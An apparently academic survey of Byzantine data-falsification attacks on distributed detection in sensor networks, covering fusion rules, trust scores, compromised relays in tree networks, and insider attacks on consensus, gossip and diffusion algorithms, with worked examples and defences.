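Under majority voting, one compromised node that always reports the opposite of the truth multiplies the error rate by 3.1 in a network of five sensors, 2.8 in one of 11 and 2.7 in one of 21. This factor hardly changes as the network grows, but the error rate with all sensors honest falls rapidly. A network of 21 sensors with one compromised node errs 0.26% of the time, less than a quarter of the error rate of 11 honest sensors.

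These results assume that the centre is honest and receives every report intact. In a tree network, a compromised relay could alter or drop reports on their way to the centre. The results also assume that the honest sensors' errors are independent. If a passing lorry shakes every vibration sensor at once, adding more sensors will not reduce the error at the calculated rate.

The centre must also know roughly what fraction of the nodes an attacker could control. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* assumes that the centre knows this fraction. The paper suggests that the centre could learn it from reports over time, but doesn't work out how. The centre can learn little from past reports about a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, even if all the nodes share it.

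### Limiting the weight of one report

A fusion centre that multiplies likelihood ratios can give one report too much weight. Suppose the sensors can also send "certain", and an honest sensor does so half the time when an intruder is present but only once in five million times when none is. If the centre assumes the report is honest, it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.5 million. Ten "absent" reports that each divide the ratio by four together divide it by only about a million, so a single compromised node can outweigh ten honest ones.

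A censored likelihood ratio confines each report's factor to a fixed range. The designer can calculate the range from the fraction of nodes that may be compromised. If 1% of them send "certain" whenever no intruder is present and never when one is, the report's true factor is

(0.99 × 0.5)/(0.99 × 0.0000002 + 0.01) ≈ 50.

One node can no longer overrule a centre that uses this limit, since three "absent" reports outweigh that node's report. The most damaging attack spreads the false reports over the most misleading messages until they all have the same factor. The best defence is a test that censors at that factor. With one-bit reports from equally good sensors, censoring makes no difference, because all the factors shrink together and majority vote remains the best rule.

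A designer needs only an upper bound on the number of compromised nodes to build such a test. Kailkhura and colleagues show that if the test is designed for the worst attack by a fraction α̃ of the nodes, its error exponent will be at least as good for any smaller fraction. The guarantee does not hold if the real fraction is larger. Setting the bound very high also weakens the test, because the centre then discounts strong evidence from honest sensors.

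### Trust scores from past reports

Censoring treats every node alike, even one that has been wrong for weeks. Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011) added a record of each node's past reports in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks*. Cognitive radios listen together to check whether a licensed frequency is free before using it. The fusion centre gives each radio a trust score, which is a running estimate of its honesty. It lowers the score when the radio's reports disagree with the joint decision, and excludes radios with low scores.

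In the 11-sensor network with one compromised node that always reports the opposite of the truth, an honest sensor's report differs from the majority decision 19.9% of the time and the compromised node's differs 96.7% of the time. If the centre excludes any node with more than six mismatches in ten decisions, it misses the compromised node in about 0.02% of ten-decision runs and wrongly excludes a given honest sensor in about 0.08%.

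The score compares each node with the majority, not with the truth, so it fails when the compromised nodes control the majority. When four nodes report the opposite of the truth, they disagree with the decision 57.7% of the time and honest sensors disagree 32.8% of the time, so the compromised nodes still score worse. With five, the compromised nodes disagree 26.2% of the time and honest sensors 53.8%, so the centre would exclude honest sensors first. A node can also earn a good score before it starts sending false reports.

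Other designs use different comparisons or penalties. Vempaty, Agrawal and colleagues (2011) compared each node's behaviour with what the centre would expect from an honest one. This can work even when most nodes are compromised. However, *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) says that it needs a very long series of observations. Chen, Park and Bian (2008) kept every node in the vote but gave those with poor scores less weight, so an honest sensor that scores poorly by chance can still contribute.

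### Using the false reports

A node that always reports the opposite of what it detects can still be useful. If the centre knows that a node is wrong 80% of the time, it can reverse the node's reports and treat it as one that is right 80% of the time. Abrardo and colleagues therefore argue against simply discarding reports from suspect nodes. Their fusion centre collects reports about T successive situations and decides them all together.

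Let ε be the probability that an honest node's report is wrong. A compromised node reverses each verdict with probability P_mal, so the probability that its report is wrong is

δ = ε(1−P_mal) + (1−ε)P_mal.

The centre considers every possible sequence of "present" and "absent" and counts how many of each node's reports match it. If node i matches the sequence nᵢ times, and each node is compromised independently with probability α, the node contributes the factor

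(1−α)(1−ε)^nᵢ ε^(T−nᵢ) + α(1−δ)^nᵢ δ^(T−nᵢ).

The centre multiplies these factors over all nodes and chooses the sequence with the largest product. Suppose ε = 0.2, P_mal = 1 and T = 10. If a sequence is correct, an honest node is very unlikely to match it only once, but a compromised node could easily do so. The second term then dominates, so the node's reports count as evidence for the sequence even though nine of the ten disagree with it.

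This rule requires a lot of prior knowledge. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) compares cases where the centre knows more or less about the compromised nodes. With no information about which nodes are compromised, the centre has to treat each as equally likely to be honest or compromised, and if compromised nodes always reverse their verdicts, it can learn nothing from the reports. It does better if it knows the average number of compromised nodes, the exact number, or that fewer than half are compromised.

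The calculation can also become large. If exactly 8 of the 20 nodes are compromised, there are 125,970 ways to choose them. Abrardo and colleagues reuse intermediate results to reduce this to about 104 operations per sequence. The number of sequences still doubles with each additional situation, so the method suits only short series.

### When reversing every verdict is not the best attack

Whether a compromised node does the most harm by always reversing its verdicts depends partly on how often the signal is present. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* gives an example where the signal is present 90% of the time, and sensors have a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1. Two thirds of their "absent" verdicts are then wrong. An attacker who doesn't know the fusion rule, and so tries to make the individual reports wrong as often as possible, should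 therefore change only "present" to "absent" and leave the "absent" verdicts as they are.

The attacker's best choice also depends on how the centre responds. Take 11 sensors with the same detection and false-alarm probabilities, a signal that is present 60% of the time, and an attacker who controls each sensor with probability 30%. (The paper's own illustration for such sensors uses 37%, which is above the 31% or so that its theorem allows.) The binomial formula gives these errors:

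| Attack | Centre keeps the majority rule | Centre chooses the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every verdict | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| Only change 1 to 0 | 20.5% | 2.2% |

Suppressing alarms does more damage under the majority rule. These sensors miss intruders more often than they raise false alarms, so the required six 1s are already fairly hard to reach. A node that also reversed its 0s would sometimes supply the missing 1 when an intruder was present.

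A centre that knows about the attack can lower its threshold to three 1s, because hardly any 1s arrive when the signal is absent. If the compromised nodes reverse every verdict, its best option is to lower the threshold to five, which hardly helps. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* proves that if the centre knows the attack and chooses its best threshold, reversing every verdict is the most damaging strategy for an attacker who controls up to half the nodes.

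That proof covers a centre that processes each set of reports separately. A centre that observes the same nodes repeatedly can learn which ones send false reports. Abrardo and colleagues simulated this with their optimal fusion rule, for compromised nodes that reverse their decisions either half the time or always. In the middle columns, the centre has only the probability that each node is compromised. In the last two, it has the exact number of compromised nodes.

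| Nodes (compromised, on average or exactly) | Observations | Probability known: reverse half | Probability known: reverse all | Number known: reverse half | Number known: reverse all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (7) | 4 | 1.3% | 31.6% | 0.45% | 3.57% |
| 11 (5) | 9 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.93% | 0.46% |
| 10 (4) | 10 | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 (2) | 15 | 8.1% | 31.9% | 3.39% | 0.87% |

If the centre knows how many nodes are compromised and has at least nine observations, reversing every verdict is a less effective attack than reversing half of them at random. Full reversal makes the compromised nodes easy to identify, and the centre can then turn their reports back into useful evidence. When a node reverses half its verdicts at random, its reports carry no information, so the centre learns nothing from them even after identifying the node.

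In the ten-node case, the error is 26.6% when each node has a 40% chance of being compromised and 0.11% when exactly four are, although the average number compromised is the same. After ten observations, the centre can easily sort the nodes into two groups that contradict each other. If exactly four nodes are known to be compromised, the group of six must be the honest one. If each node has a 40% chance of being compromised, the dishonest group is larger 16.6% of the time and equally large 20.1% of the time. Accepting the larger group and breaking ties at random would therefore give the wrong answer in 26.7% of cases, almost exactly the simulated error. So nearly all the error comes from cases where at least half the nodes are compromised.

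In practice, the centre doesn't know how often the compromised nodes will lie. Abrardo and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker chooses that probability, P_mal, and the centre guesses it, neither knowing the other's choice. The attacker wants the highest error and the centre the lowest. At an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. In their simulations, the error at equilibrium was lower than with the earlier methods they tested, including the trust scores of Rawat and colleagues.

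With 20 nodes and four observations, Kallas found an equilibrium in fixed choices when six or nine nodes were compromised, but not when eight were. With eight, the attacker could pick a better P_mal against any guess the centre always made, and the centre could improve its guess against any P_mal the attacker always used. Both sides therefore have to choose at random, with calculated probabilities.

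## Compromised relays in tree networks, 2013 to 2015

An attacker who knows only what the compromised sensors measure has to control half the nodes to blind the centre of a star network, but may need far fewer in a tree, where a relay directly below the centre may handle a third or half of all the reports. Designers build trees when some nodes are out of the centre's radio range or have too little energy to reach it.

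In *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines*, Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2013) worked out how many compromised relays an attacker needs. In their model, every node makes a one-bit local decision, and honest relays forward all bits unchanged. A compromised relay can reverse its own bit and any bit that passes through it.

### Coverage

A node's coverage is the node itself plus all the nodes whose reports pass through it. A leaf has no nodes below it, so it covers only itself.

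Suppose a tree has K levels, with level 1 directly below the centre, and every relay has the same number of children (nodes that report directly to it). Level k has N_k nodes, of which B_k are compromised, and the network has N nodes in total. Theorem 1 of the 2013 paper states that the attacker can blind the centre if and only if

Σₖ (B_k/N_k)(N_k + N_{k+1} + … + N_K) ≥ N/2.

Each term is the number of nodes covered by the compromised nodes at one level. The attacker can therefore blind the centre if and only if compromised nodes cover at least half the network.

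This condition is the same as for a star network, except that it applies to covered nodes rather than compromised ones, because the attacker can reverse a report from either. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that when fewer than half the nodes are covered, reversing every bit is again the most damaging attack.

A three-level tree with two branches per node has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 nodes below the centre. Each node directly below the centre covers seven of them, counting itself, two relays and four leaves. Compromising one such node is therefore enough to blind the centre, whereas an attacker would need to compromise seven nodes in a star of 14. An attacker who could reach only the tree's leaves would also need seven of the eight.

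With three branches per node, the tree has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 nodes, and a node directly below the centre covers 13. The attacker must cover at least 19.5, so one such node isn't enough, but two are, because they cover 26. An attacker limited to leaves would need 20 of them.

A compromised relay can seriously impair detection without blinding the centre. The table gives the error of a majority vote in the 39-node tree when each sensor is independently wrong 20% of the time and the compromised node reverses every bit it handles. The values come from the binomial formula.

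| Compromised node | Nodes covered | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0013% |
| One leaf | 1 | 0.0029% |
| One relay at level 2 | 4 | 0.028% |
| One relay at level 1 | 13 | 6.0% |

The leaf roughly doubles a tiny error rate, while the relay at level 1 multiplies it about 4,500 times.

Adding levels to the tree doesn't reduce the power of the top relays, because each node directly below the centre always covers exactly 1/*a* of the network, where *a* is the number of branches per node. A single node can still blind the centre in a ten-level tree with two branches per node, which has 2,046 nodes.

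The theorem assumes that the centre ignores which node sent each bit. Kailkhura and colleagues make this assumption because relays may leave out the senders' identities to save energy, and a compromised relay could alter them anyway.

They also assume that no path from a leaf to the centre contains two compromised nodes, because the second could flip the bits back. Attackers who coordinate can avoid this by having only one of the two nodes alter the reports. The second node then adds no coverage, so an attacker has little reason to compromise it unless the defender might remove the first.

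### A centre that knows the source

In *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2014), the centre can identify which node each bit came from, for example because every node transmits in its own time slot. The centre then weights the reports from each level according to how likely a compromised node is to have altered them.

Reports from deeper levels pass through more relays, so they are at least as likely to be altered as those from higher up. If the attacker makes one level's reports useless, it can do the same to every level below. The centre's best response is to ignore those levels and treat the rest as a shorter tree. The attacker can make every level's reports useless only by compromising at least half the nodes directly below the centre.

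In the 39-node tree, 20 compromised leaves no longer blind the centre, because the 12 reports from the upper two levels still arrive intact and a majority vote on those alone has an error of 1.2%. But attacks on the top relays are as effective as before. Compromising two of the three still blinds the centre. Compromising one alters the same share of reports from every level, so all the weights stay equal and the error is still 6.0%.

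The centre could make fewer errors under attack by also grouping the reports by branch. If it took a majority vote within each of the three branches and then among the three results, its error rate with one compromised top relay would be only 1.4%. With every node honest, however, the error rate would be 0.015% instead of 0.0013%.

### Finding the compromised relay

The 2014 paper also proposes a way to identify compromised nodes, even when the centre is blind. The method requires an anchor, a node that the centre knows to be honest. The centre can be its own anchor if it can observe the scene directly.

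Over T successive situations, the centre counts how often each node's reports disagree with the anchor's. Compromised nodes can't control the anchor's reports, although they can control a majority vote. The centre first tests the nodes directly below it and flags any whose count exceeds a threshold. It doesn't test the nodes below a flagged relay, since the relay may have altered their reports. If a relay passes, the centre tests its children in the same way, and so on down the tree.

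Kailkhura and colleagues calculated results for a five-level tree with an anchor whose detection probability was 0.9 and false-alarm probability was 0.1. They set thresholds so that an honest node's own count would exceed its threshold at most 1% of the time. They report that 25 situations were enough to isolate almost all the compromised nodes.

The chance of isolating a compromised node depends on how often the signal is present. The weakest sensors in the paper's example detect only 60% of signals. While a signal is present, an honest sensor of this kind disagrees with the anchor 42% of the time and a compromised one 58%. If the signal stays present for all 25 situations, the paper's formula gives only about a one-in-four chance of isolating a compromised node with such a weak sensor. A mix of situations with and without the signal makes compromised nodes much easier to distinguish from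 honest ones, because when there is no signal, honest sensors disagree with the anchor 18% of the time and compromised ones 82%.

An attacker could also stay below the threshold by reversing reports only occasionally. Because the centre doesn't test the nodes below a flagged relay, it would miss a second compromised node there, so the operator would have to run the test again after replacing the relay.

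### Choosing a tree under attack

A designer can also choose a tree in which each relay covers less of the network. The 2013 paper models this choice as a contest between a designer and an attacker, each with a budget. Deploying and protecting a node costs the designer the same amount as capturing it costs the attacker, and nodes nearer the centre cost more. The designer chooses the number of levels and branches, and the attacker then spends its budget capturing the nodes that cover the largest fraction of the network.

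Kailkhura and colleagues prove that adding levels never reduces this fraction, and that adding branches reduces it as long as the attacker can't already blind the centre. The best tree is therefore as shallow and wide as the constraints allow. Their algorithm starts with the fewest levels and the most branches. It removes branches if the tree is too expensive and adds a level if the tree has too few nodes.

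In one example, the designer needs at least 1,400 nodes, can use up to 11 branches per node and has a budget of 400,000. The attacker has a budget of 50. A node costs 52 at level 1, 50 at level 2 and 25 at level 3. Two levels with 11 branches per node give only 132 nodes, so the best tree has three levels and 1,463 nodes, which cost 39,897.

The attacker lacks the resources to compromise a node at level 1. Its best option is to compromise one node at level 2, which covers that node and its 11 leaves, or 0.8% of the network. A seven-level tree with three branches per node would also satisfy the designer's constraints, but the same attacker could cover 11% of it.

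The result depends heavily on the estimate of the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 52 instead of 50 could compromise a node at level 1 and cover 9.1% of the best tree.

The 2014 paper covers how to divide protection among the nodes of a fixed tree. In its example, six upper nodes have two children each, and the designer can spend 4, 3 or 2 on protecting each node, with a different amount for each level. The designer's budget is 60 and the attacker's is 11. The paper's solution is to spend 4 on each upper node and 3 on each lower one. The attacker can then capture two upper nodes and one lower node, which together cover 7 of the 18 nodes. If the designer spent only 3 on each upper node, the attacker could capture three of the six and blind the centre. Spending 2 on each lower node would have been enough, since the attacker could still afford only one of them after capturing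 two upper nodes.

### Relays that combine reports

The results so far concern relays that forward each report separately, but some relays combine their children's reports into one. Kailkhura, Vempaty and Varshney (2014), in *Distributed Inference in Tree Networks using Coding Theory*, designed a network of such relays to choose among several classes. Only the leaves observe the scene. Each relay uses its children's bits to choose a class, then sends one bit that depends on its choice.

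Each class has its own pattern of bits. The centre compares the bits it receives with each pattern and chooses the class whose pattern differs in the fewest places. One example has 399 nodes, seven branches per node and four classes. At the top of this tree, any two patterns differ in at least three of their seven places. A single false bit therefore can't change the decision, even though the relay that sent it covers 57 nodes, but two false bits can change it.

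Kailkhura and colleagues simulated links that reversed 5% or 10% of the bits at random, and the network still classified reasonably well. They didn't simulate an attacker, who could choose the most damaging relays instead of spreading the errors at random.

### Authentication, extra routes and protected relays

Authenticating each report prevents a relay from flipping other nodes' bits. Each node shares a key with the centre and uses it to compute a tag from its bit, its identity and the round number. If a relay without that key alters any of these, the tag becomes invalid.

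The relay can still drop reports. In the 39-node tree, a top relay that dropped all 12 reports from below and reversed its own would cause an error of about 0.05%, compared with 6.0% if it could reverse all 13. The nodes should also encrypt their bits, because otherwise the relay could read them and drop only the 1s. These protections take energy, because a 32-bit tag makes a one-bit report 33 times as long.

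Separate tags don't help if relays add up the reports, because the centre receives only the total. *Share and Disperse*, a paper on compromised relays in sensor networks, says that a scheme by Hu and Evans protects such totals but fails if two consecutive relays are compromised. *Secure Hierarchical In-Network Aggregation in Sensor Networks* presents a stronger method that works in any tree. It detects any manipulation of the total beyond what the attacker could achieve by having compromised nodes report false readings of their own. Detection doesn't recover the correct total, however, so one compromised relay can leave the centre without a result in every round.

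Sending each report to the centre by several routes reduces the damage from dropped reports. If reports are authenticated, two routes that share no relay are enough to get a report past one compromised relay. Without authentication, three are needed, because the centre can't tell which of two conflicting copies is false. The extra routes multiply the number of transmissions. *Share and Disperse* also uses several routes to keep readings secret, splitting each one so that no relay has all of it.

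The centre needs an accurate record of the route each copy took. Otherwise, one relay could make its false copies appear to have come by different routes. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) still assumes that compromised relays can change the values they forward but not the recorded route.

Protecting high relays better makes the most damaging nodes harder to capture. If the three top relays of the 39-node tree were completely secure, an attacker would need five of the nine relays at level 2 to blind a centre that ignores the source. With all 12 relays secure, the attacker would need 20 leaves. Tamper-resistant cases can protect relays from an attacker who has to open the device, but the relays also need secure software to resist attacks by radio.

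## How one node steers a network without a centre, 2003 to 2020

One compromised node can set the value that every other node ends up with, even in a network of peers, which has no fusion centre or top relay for an attacker to capture.

### The stubborn node

In the simplest form of consensus, node i holds a value xᵢ and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' values:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)].

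The sum runs over the neighbours, and the step size ε sets how far the node moves. If every node follows the rule and ε is small enough, all the values converge to the average of the starting values.

In a network of four nodes that are all linked to each other, setting ε = 1/4 makes each node replace its value with the average of all four. Suppose three nodes start at 0 and the fourth starts at 1. If the fourth node follows the rule, all four settle at 0.25 after one step.

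A stubborn node takes part in consensus but never changes its own value. If the fourth node is stubborn and stays at 1, the honest nodes move to 0.25, then to 0.44, then to 0.58. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so their value after t steps is

1 − 0.75ᵗ,

which is about 0.94 after ten steps. An honest outlier affects the average once, but the stubborn node pulls on it at every step. Nothing pulls the other way, because the honest nodes don't measure again.

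A larger network only slows this down. With 100 fully linked nodes, each step closes 1% of the gap, and the honest nodes need about 286 steps to reach 0.94. The layout also affects the speed. If the four nodes form a chain with the stubborn node at one end and ε = 1/3, the honest values after ten steps are 0.73, 0.51 and 0.38, and the farthest node takes about 45 steps to reach 0.94.

Stopping the exchanges between nodes early limits the damage from an attack, but the nodes need those exchanges to average out their measurement noise. *Randomized gossip algorithms under attack* (2013) analyses this trade-off for fully connected networks with several colluding nodes. After some initial steps, further exchanges make the honest nodes' estimates less accurate on average.

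### Averaging evidence for a joint decision

Nodes can use consensus to make a detection decision without a fusion centre. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney, 2015) examines a scheme in which each sensor adds up the energy of M signal samples. Noise alone gives an average total of Mσ², where σ² is the noise variance, and a signal of strength η adds ησ². The nodes average their totals by consensus and compare the result with the same threshold, so each reaches the decision that a fusion centre would have reached from all the readings.

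Kailkhura and colleagues model an attacker that falsifies a node's starting value but then follows the averaging rule. The attacker knows whether the signal is present. With probability P, it adds Δ to the node's reading when the signal is absent and subtracts Δ when it is present. They chose this attack because they consider a node that breaks the averaging rule easy to identify. That may be optimistic, since at least one method for identifying such nodes requires a highly connected network in which every node knows the whole layout.

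A false starting value affects the average only once, but it can be as large as the attacker likes. With equal weights and N₁ compromised nodes out of N, the average result is the same with and without a signal when

N₁/N = ησ²/(2PΔ).

The paper calls such a network blind. This is a weaker condition than blinding a fusion centre, because only the averages coincide and the spread of the results may still differ.

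In an example with six nodes, two compromised nodes are enough to blind the network. The better-placed sensors have more weight here, and the published signal strengths imply that the attacker needs PΔ of about 4.3. By the same formula, node 1 could blind the network alone if it shifted each of its readings by 7.6. Random noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 4.9, so a single reading shifted by this much wouldn't stand out.

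Kailkhura and colleagues also calculate each node's error probabilities before the averaging settles. The nodes closest to the attacker receive the false data first. In the six-node network, compromised node 2 is linked directly to honest nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 5 and 6 receive data only from node 4, so no false data reaches them until the second exchange.

The paper describes the damage during this period as severe, but its numerical example is hard to rely on because the printed step size is 0.69, and any step above 0.4 makes the averaging in this network diverge. With a smaller step and 12 samples per reading, as in the paper's previous example, the formulas give a final false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, compared with 1.2% without the attack. Detection falls by only one or two percentage points. The attack in this example has a tenth of the strength needed for blinding.

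### Letting neighbours set the weights

Some consensus schemes give accurate sensors more weight, and in the usual version each node sets its own weight. A node with a large weight changes its value less at each step and counts for more in the final average. If five nodes have a weight of 1 and a compromised node sets its weight to 95, its reading gets 95% of the weight in that average. Kailkhura and colleagues point out that no algorithm can detect this attack from the weight alone, because an honest node could have set the same one.

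They propose letting the neighbours apply the weight instead:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ wⱼ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)].

They also derive the best weights for separating the two hypotheses. An honest node should have the weight η/(2Mσ²), and a compromised node

(ησ² − 2PΔ)/[Δ²P(1−P) + 2Mσ⁴].

With M = 12, η = 3, σ² = 0.5, P = 0.5 and Δ = 9, an honest node gets a weight of 0.25 and a compromised one gets −0.29. The negative weight makes the false readings usable as evidence. In the paper's calculations, this weighting works better than treating all nodes equally or removing the compromised ones.

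An attacker who shifts readings this far helps the defender. The compromised node provides almost six times as much evidence as an honest one, measured as the squared gap between the average readings under the two hypotheses, divided by the variance of the readings without a signal. A cleverer attacker would choose Δ = 1.5, which would make the compromised node's average reading the same under both hypotheses and its best weight zero.

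Negative weights can also prevent the averaging from converging. The paper suggests adding a constant to make them non-negative and adjusting the decision threshold to compensate.

In practice, the nodes have to estimate P and Δ from their neighbours' past readings. In a simulation, they processed situations in batches of 20 and, after four batches, performed nearly as well as with the ideal weights. But they need feedback afterwards on whether the signal was present in each situation, and, as with trust scores, a compromised node could behave honestly until the learning is over. The method also doesn't stop a stubborn node, because its neighbours' values will eventually converge to its own as long as they give it any positive weight.

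### One insider in a gossiping network

In randomized gossip, a randomly chosen node picks a neighbour, and both replace their values with their average. Gentz, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Data Injection Attacks in Randomized Gossiping*, studied a stubborn insider in such a network. A value that never changed would expose the insider, so it sends its target value α plus random noise. The noise fades as fast as honest nodes normally converge, so the insider appears to settle like the others.

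Let the vector r contain the honest nodes' values. On average, each exchange changes them to

r(t+1) = Dr(t) + bα,

where D contains the weights that honest nodes give each other and b the weights they give the insider. Each row of D, together with the matching entry of b, adds up to 1. If the honest nodes are connected to each other and at least one has a link to the insider, then Dᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows. The starting values disappear, and every honest node ends up at α. In the four-node example, each row of D adds up to 0.75, which is why the gap shrinks as 0.75ᵗ.

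Several insiders must agree on a target value to stay hidden. When Gentz and colleagues simulated two insiders, one fixed at 0 and the other at 1, the honest nodes' values kept fluctuating between the two, which would reveal the attack.

The honest nodes can also look for a single insider by comparing many runs of the consensus, each with new measurements. In the simulations, honest nodes start at 0.5 on average and the insider's target averages 0. On average, an honest neighbour's value therefore falls by about 0.5 over a run, while the insider's barely changes. If one neighbour's change differs clearly from the others', a node concludes that an insider is nearby and looks for the neighbour whose value hardly moved.

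Another test compares neighbours throughout each run. The insider stays near its target while the honest values are still moving towards it, so each node adds up the gaps between each neighbour's value and the neighbourhood average. This takes more computation but can detect an attack from two links away, though less reliably than from one link away.

In a network of nine nodes with four neighbours each, the honest nodes classified all their neighbours correctly 63% of the time when they compared start and end values over 25 runs. This rose to 87% when they used the whole of each run. Gentz and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best in the simulation, so a real network would probably do somewhat worse.

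A node that locates the insider can stop accepting its messages. Every neighbour has to do this, because one remaining link is enough for the attack to succeed. If four neighbours each have an independent 90% chance of locating the insider, all four will locate it only 66% of the time.

Both tests work only if the insider's average target over the runs differs from the honest nodes' average starting value. This is a serious weakness in a detection network. Suppose honest readings are around 1 with a signal and 0 without one, and the signal is present in half the runs. An insider who steers the network to 0 when the signal is present and to 1 when it is absent has an average target of 0.5, the same as the honest average. Both tests then miss the insider, although the network makes the wrong decision in every run.

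### An attacker that starts out honest

Wu, Wai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Injection Attack on Decentralized Optimization*, used the comparison of start and end values to protect a more general kind of network. Its nodes keep using their own data while they average, to find an estimate that fits all the nodes' data.

Shalom, Leshem and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Data Injection Attacks on Decentralized Statistical Estimation*, then designed an attack that evades this test. At each step, the compromised node sends a mixture:

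g(t) × (honest update) + [1 − g(t)] × (target + noise).

The proportion g(t) starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so the node's starting value looks like an honest node's and its final value is the same as every other node's. Its change over a run no longer differs from an honest neighbour's, but Shalom and colleagues prove that the node still brings the whole network to its target.

In the replacement test, each node checks the network's final estimate against its own measurements instead of examining its neighbours. If the nodes are estimating a common average, a result that hasn't been tampered with will sometimes be above a node's measurement and sometimes below it, and these mismatches average out over many runs. An attacker who pulls the result upwards by 0.5 creates an average mismatch of 0.5. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 25 runs has a standard deviation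 of about 0.2, so this attack is fairly easy to see, though a smaller pull takes more runs to detect.

This test shows that an attacker is somewhere in the network but doesn't identify the attacker. *Localization of Data Injection Attacks on Distributed M-Estimation* (Shalom, Leshem and Scaglione, 2019) proposed another local measure for doing so. An insider who reverses the evidence in every run would still pass the 2018 test, because the upward and downward mismatches cancel. A node could catch the insider by averaging the size of the mismatches regardless of sign.

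All these tests need a carefully chosen formula and threshold. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms*, trained neural networks to detect insiders instead. In their simulations, the neural networks detected and located insiders better than the hand-designed scores did. However, the training examples have to resemble the real attack, and they may not if the attacker changes tactics, as the one in 2018 did.

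### Diffusion and the captured neighbour

Nodes in a diffusion network also average their neighbours' estimates, but they take new measurements throughout. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) studies a type in which nodes may have different targets, so each must determine which neighbours' estimates to use. At every step, a node adjusts its estimate to its latest measurement, exchanges the result with its neighbours and takes a weighted average. Each adaptive weight is inversely proportional to the squared distance, smoothed over time, between the neighbour's message and the node's own previous estimate, so a neighbour ten times as far away gets a hundredth of the weight.

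This works well against a stubborn node with a fixed value, because its neighbours soon give it almost no weight. But an attacker can exploit the same rule by sending a node almost exactly its own estimate. If the node's last estimate was w and the attacker wants it to reach w*, the compromised neighbour sends

w − r(w − w*),

with a very small r. This message is closer to w than any other, closer even than the node's own estimate after its latest measurement. The node gives it nearly all the weight and stops responding to its own measurements. Each step then closes a fraction r of the gap.

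Li and colleagues simulated 100 nodes, each locating one of two targets, at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). Four compromised nodes tried to make the others report (0.5, 0.5). Each false message differed from the receiving node's estimate by a fraction r = 0.002 of the distance between that estimate and the false location. For a node that started at (0.1, 0.1), the first difference was only 0.0011. After about 3,000 steps, 0.25% of the original distance remained, and every neighbour of a compromised node had reached the false location. All the other honest nodes found their correct targets.

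The attacker needs to know each victim's current estimate, which it can calculate from the victim's measurements and settings. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only intercept the messages between nodes and had to guess the rest. This weaker attacker captured a few neighbours, but most still found their targets.

To defend itself, each node can discard the messages of F neighbours, choosing those whose removal best fits its own recent measurements. In the simulation, no honest node had more than one compromised neighbour, and F = 1 stopped the attack. With F = 5, the nodes discarded so much useful information that they did about as badly as nodes working alone.

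### Why one attack reaches everyone and the other stops

Li and colleagues argue that a compromised node cannot change the final estimate of any node beyond its immediate neighbours, but the insider in the gossip network and the attacker in Wu and colleagues' 2018 network reach every node. The difference comes partly from whether nodes keep using their own measurements and partly from how they weight their neighbours.

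A simple model separates the two. Place honest nodes in a long chain with a stubborn node fixed at 1 at one end, and suppose that the correct value is 0. Each honest node has fixed weights for its neighbours and a pull of strength μ towards its own new measurements. Ignoring noise, its value changes to

xᵢ + ¼(xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ) + ¼(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) − μxᵢ.

Once the values settle, each is a constant fraction s of the value one link closer to the attacker, where s + 1/s = 2 + 4μ. The table gives the final values; the correct value is 0.

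| Pull of new measurements (μ) | 1 link from the attacker | 3 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

In randomized gossip, nodes measure once and then only average, so μ is 0 and the false value reaches everyone. The nodes in Wu and colleagues' 2018 network use their own data at every step, but designers shrink that adjustment to zero over time so that an honest network can settle on an exact answer. The attacker's pull doesn't shrink, so the false value eventually spreads through this network too.

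Diffusion nodes keep μ constant, which makes the false value fade with distance, but it takes adaptive weights to stop it at the attacker's neighbours. An honest node whose only neighbour is a captured node at 1 settles at a/(a + μ) if it gives that neighbour a fixed weight a. With μ = 0.01 and a = 0.25, that is 0.96, so the honest node is almost captured as well. If adaptive weighting has reduced a to 0.0001, the node settles at 0.01.

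The captured node can't pass the attack on because it still runs the honest program. It sends its own false estimate rather than a message tailored to the next node's estimate, and the next node gives this distant value very little weight. In their proof, Li and colleagues go further and argue that the weight falls to zero and the next node reaches its correct estimate, because a node can't remain at a false value while new measurements keep pushing it by random amounts. This argument doesn't strictly rule out a small bias like the 0.01 above, but the simulation shows no visible effect beyond the neighbours.

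To capture a whole diffusion network, an attacker has to compromise enough nodes that every honest node has a compromised neighbour. On a ten-by-ten grid, this takes at least 20 of the 100 nodes, because each node has at most four neighbours. In a fully connected network, one compromised node is enough.

Adaptive weights contain the attack but make the nodes next to the attacker more vulnerable. In the chain with fixed weights and μ = 0.1, the attacker's neighbour ends up at 0.54, roughly halfway to the false value of 1. With adaptive weights, an attacker who knows that neighbour's estimate can move it all the way to 1.

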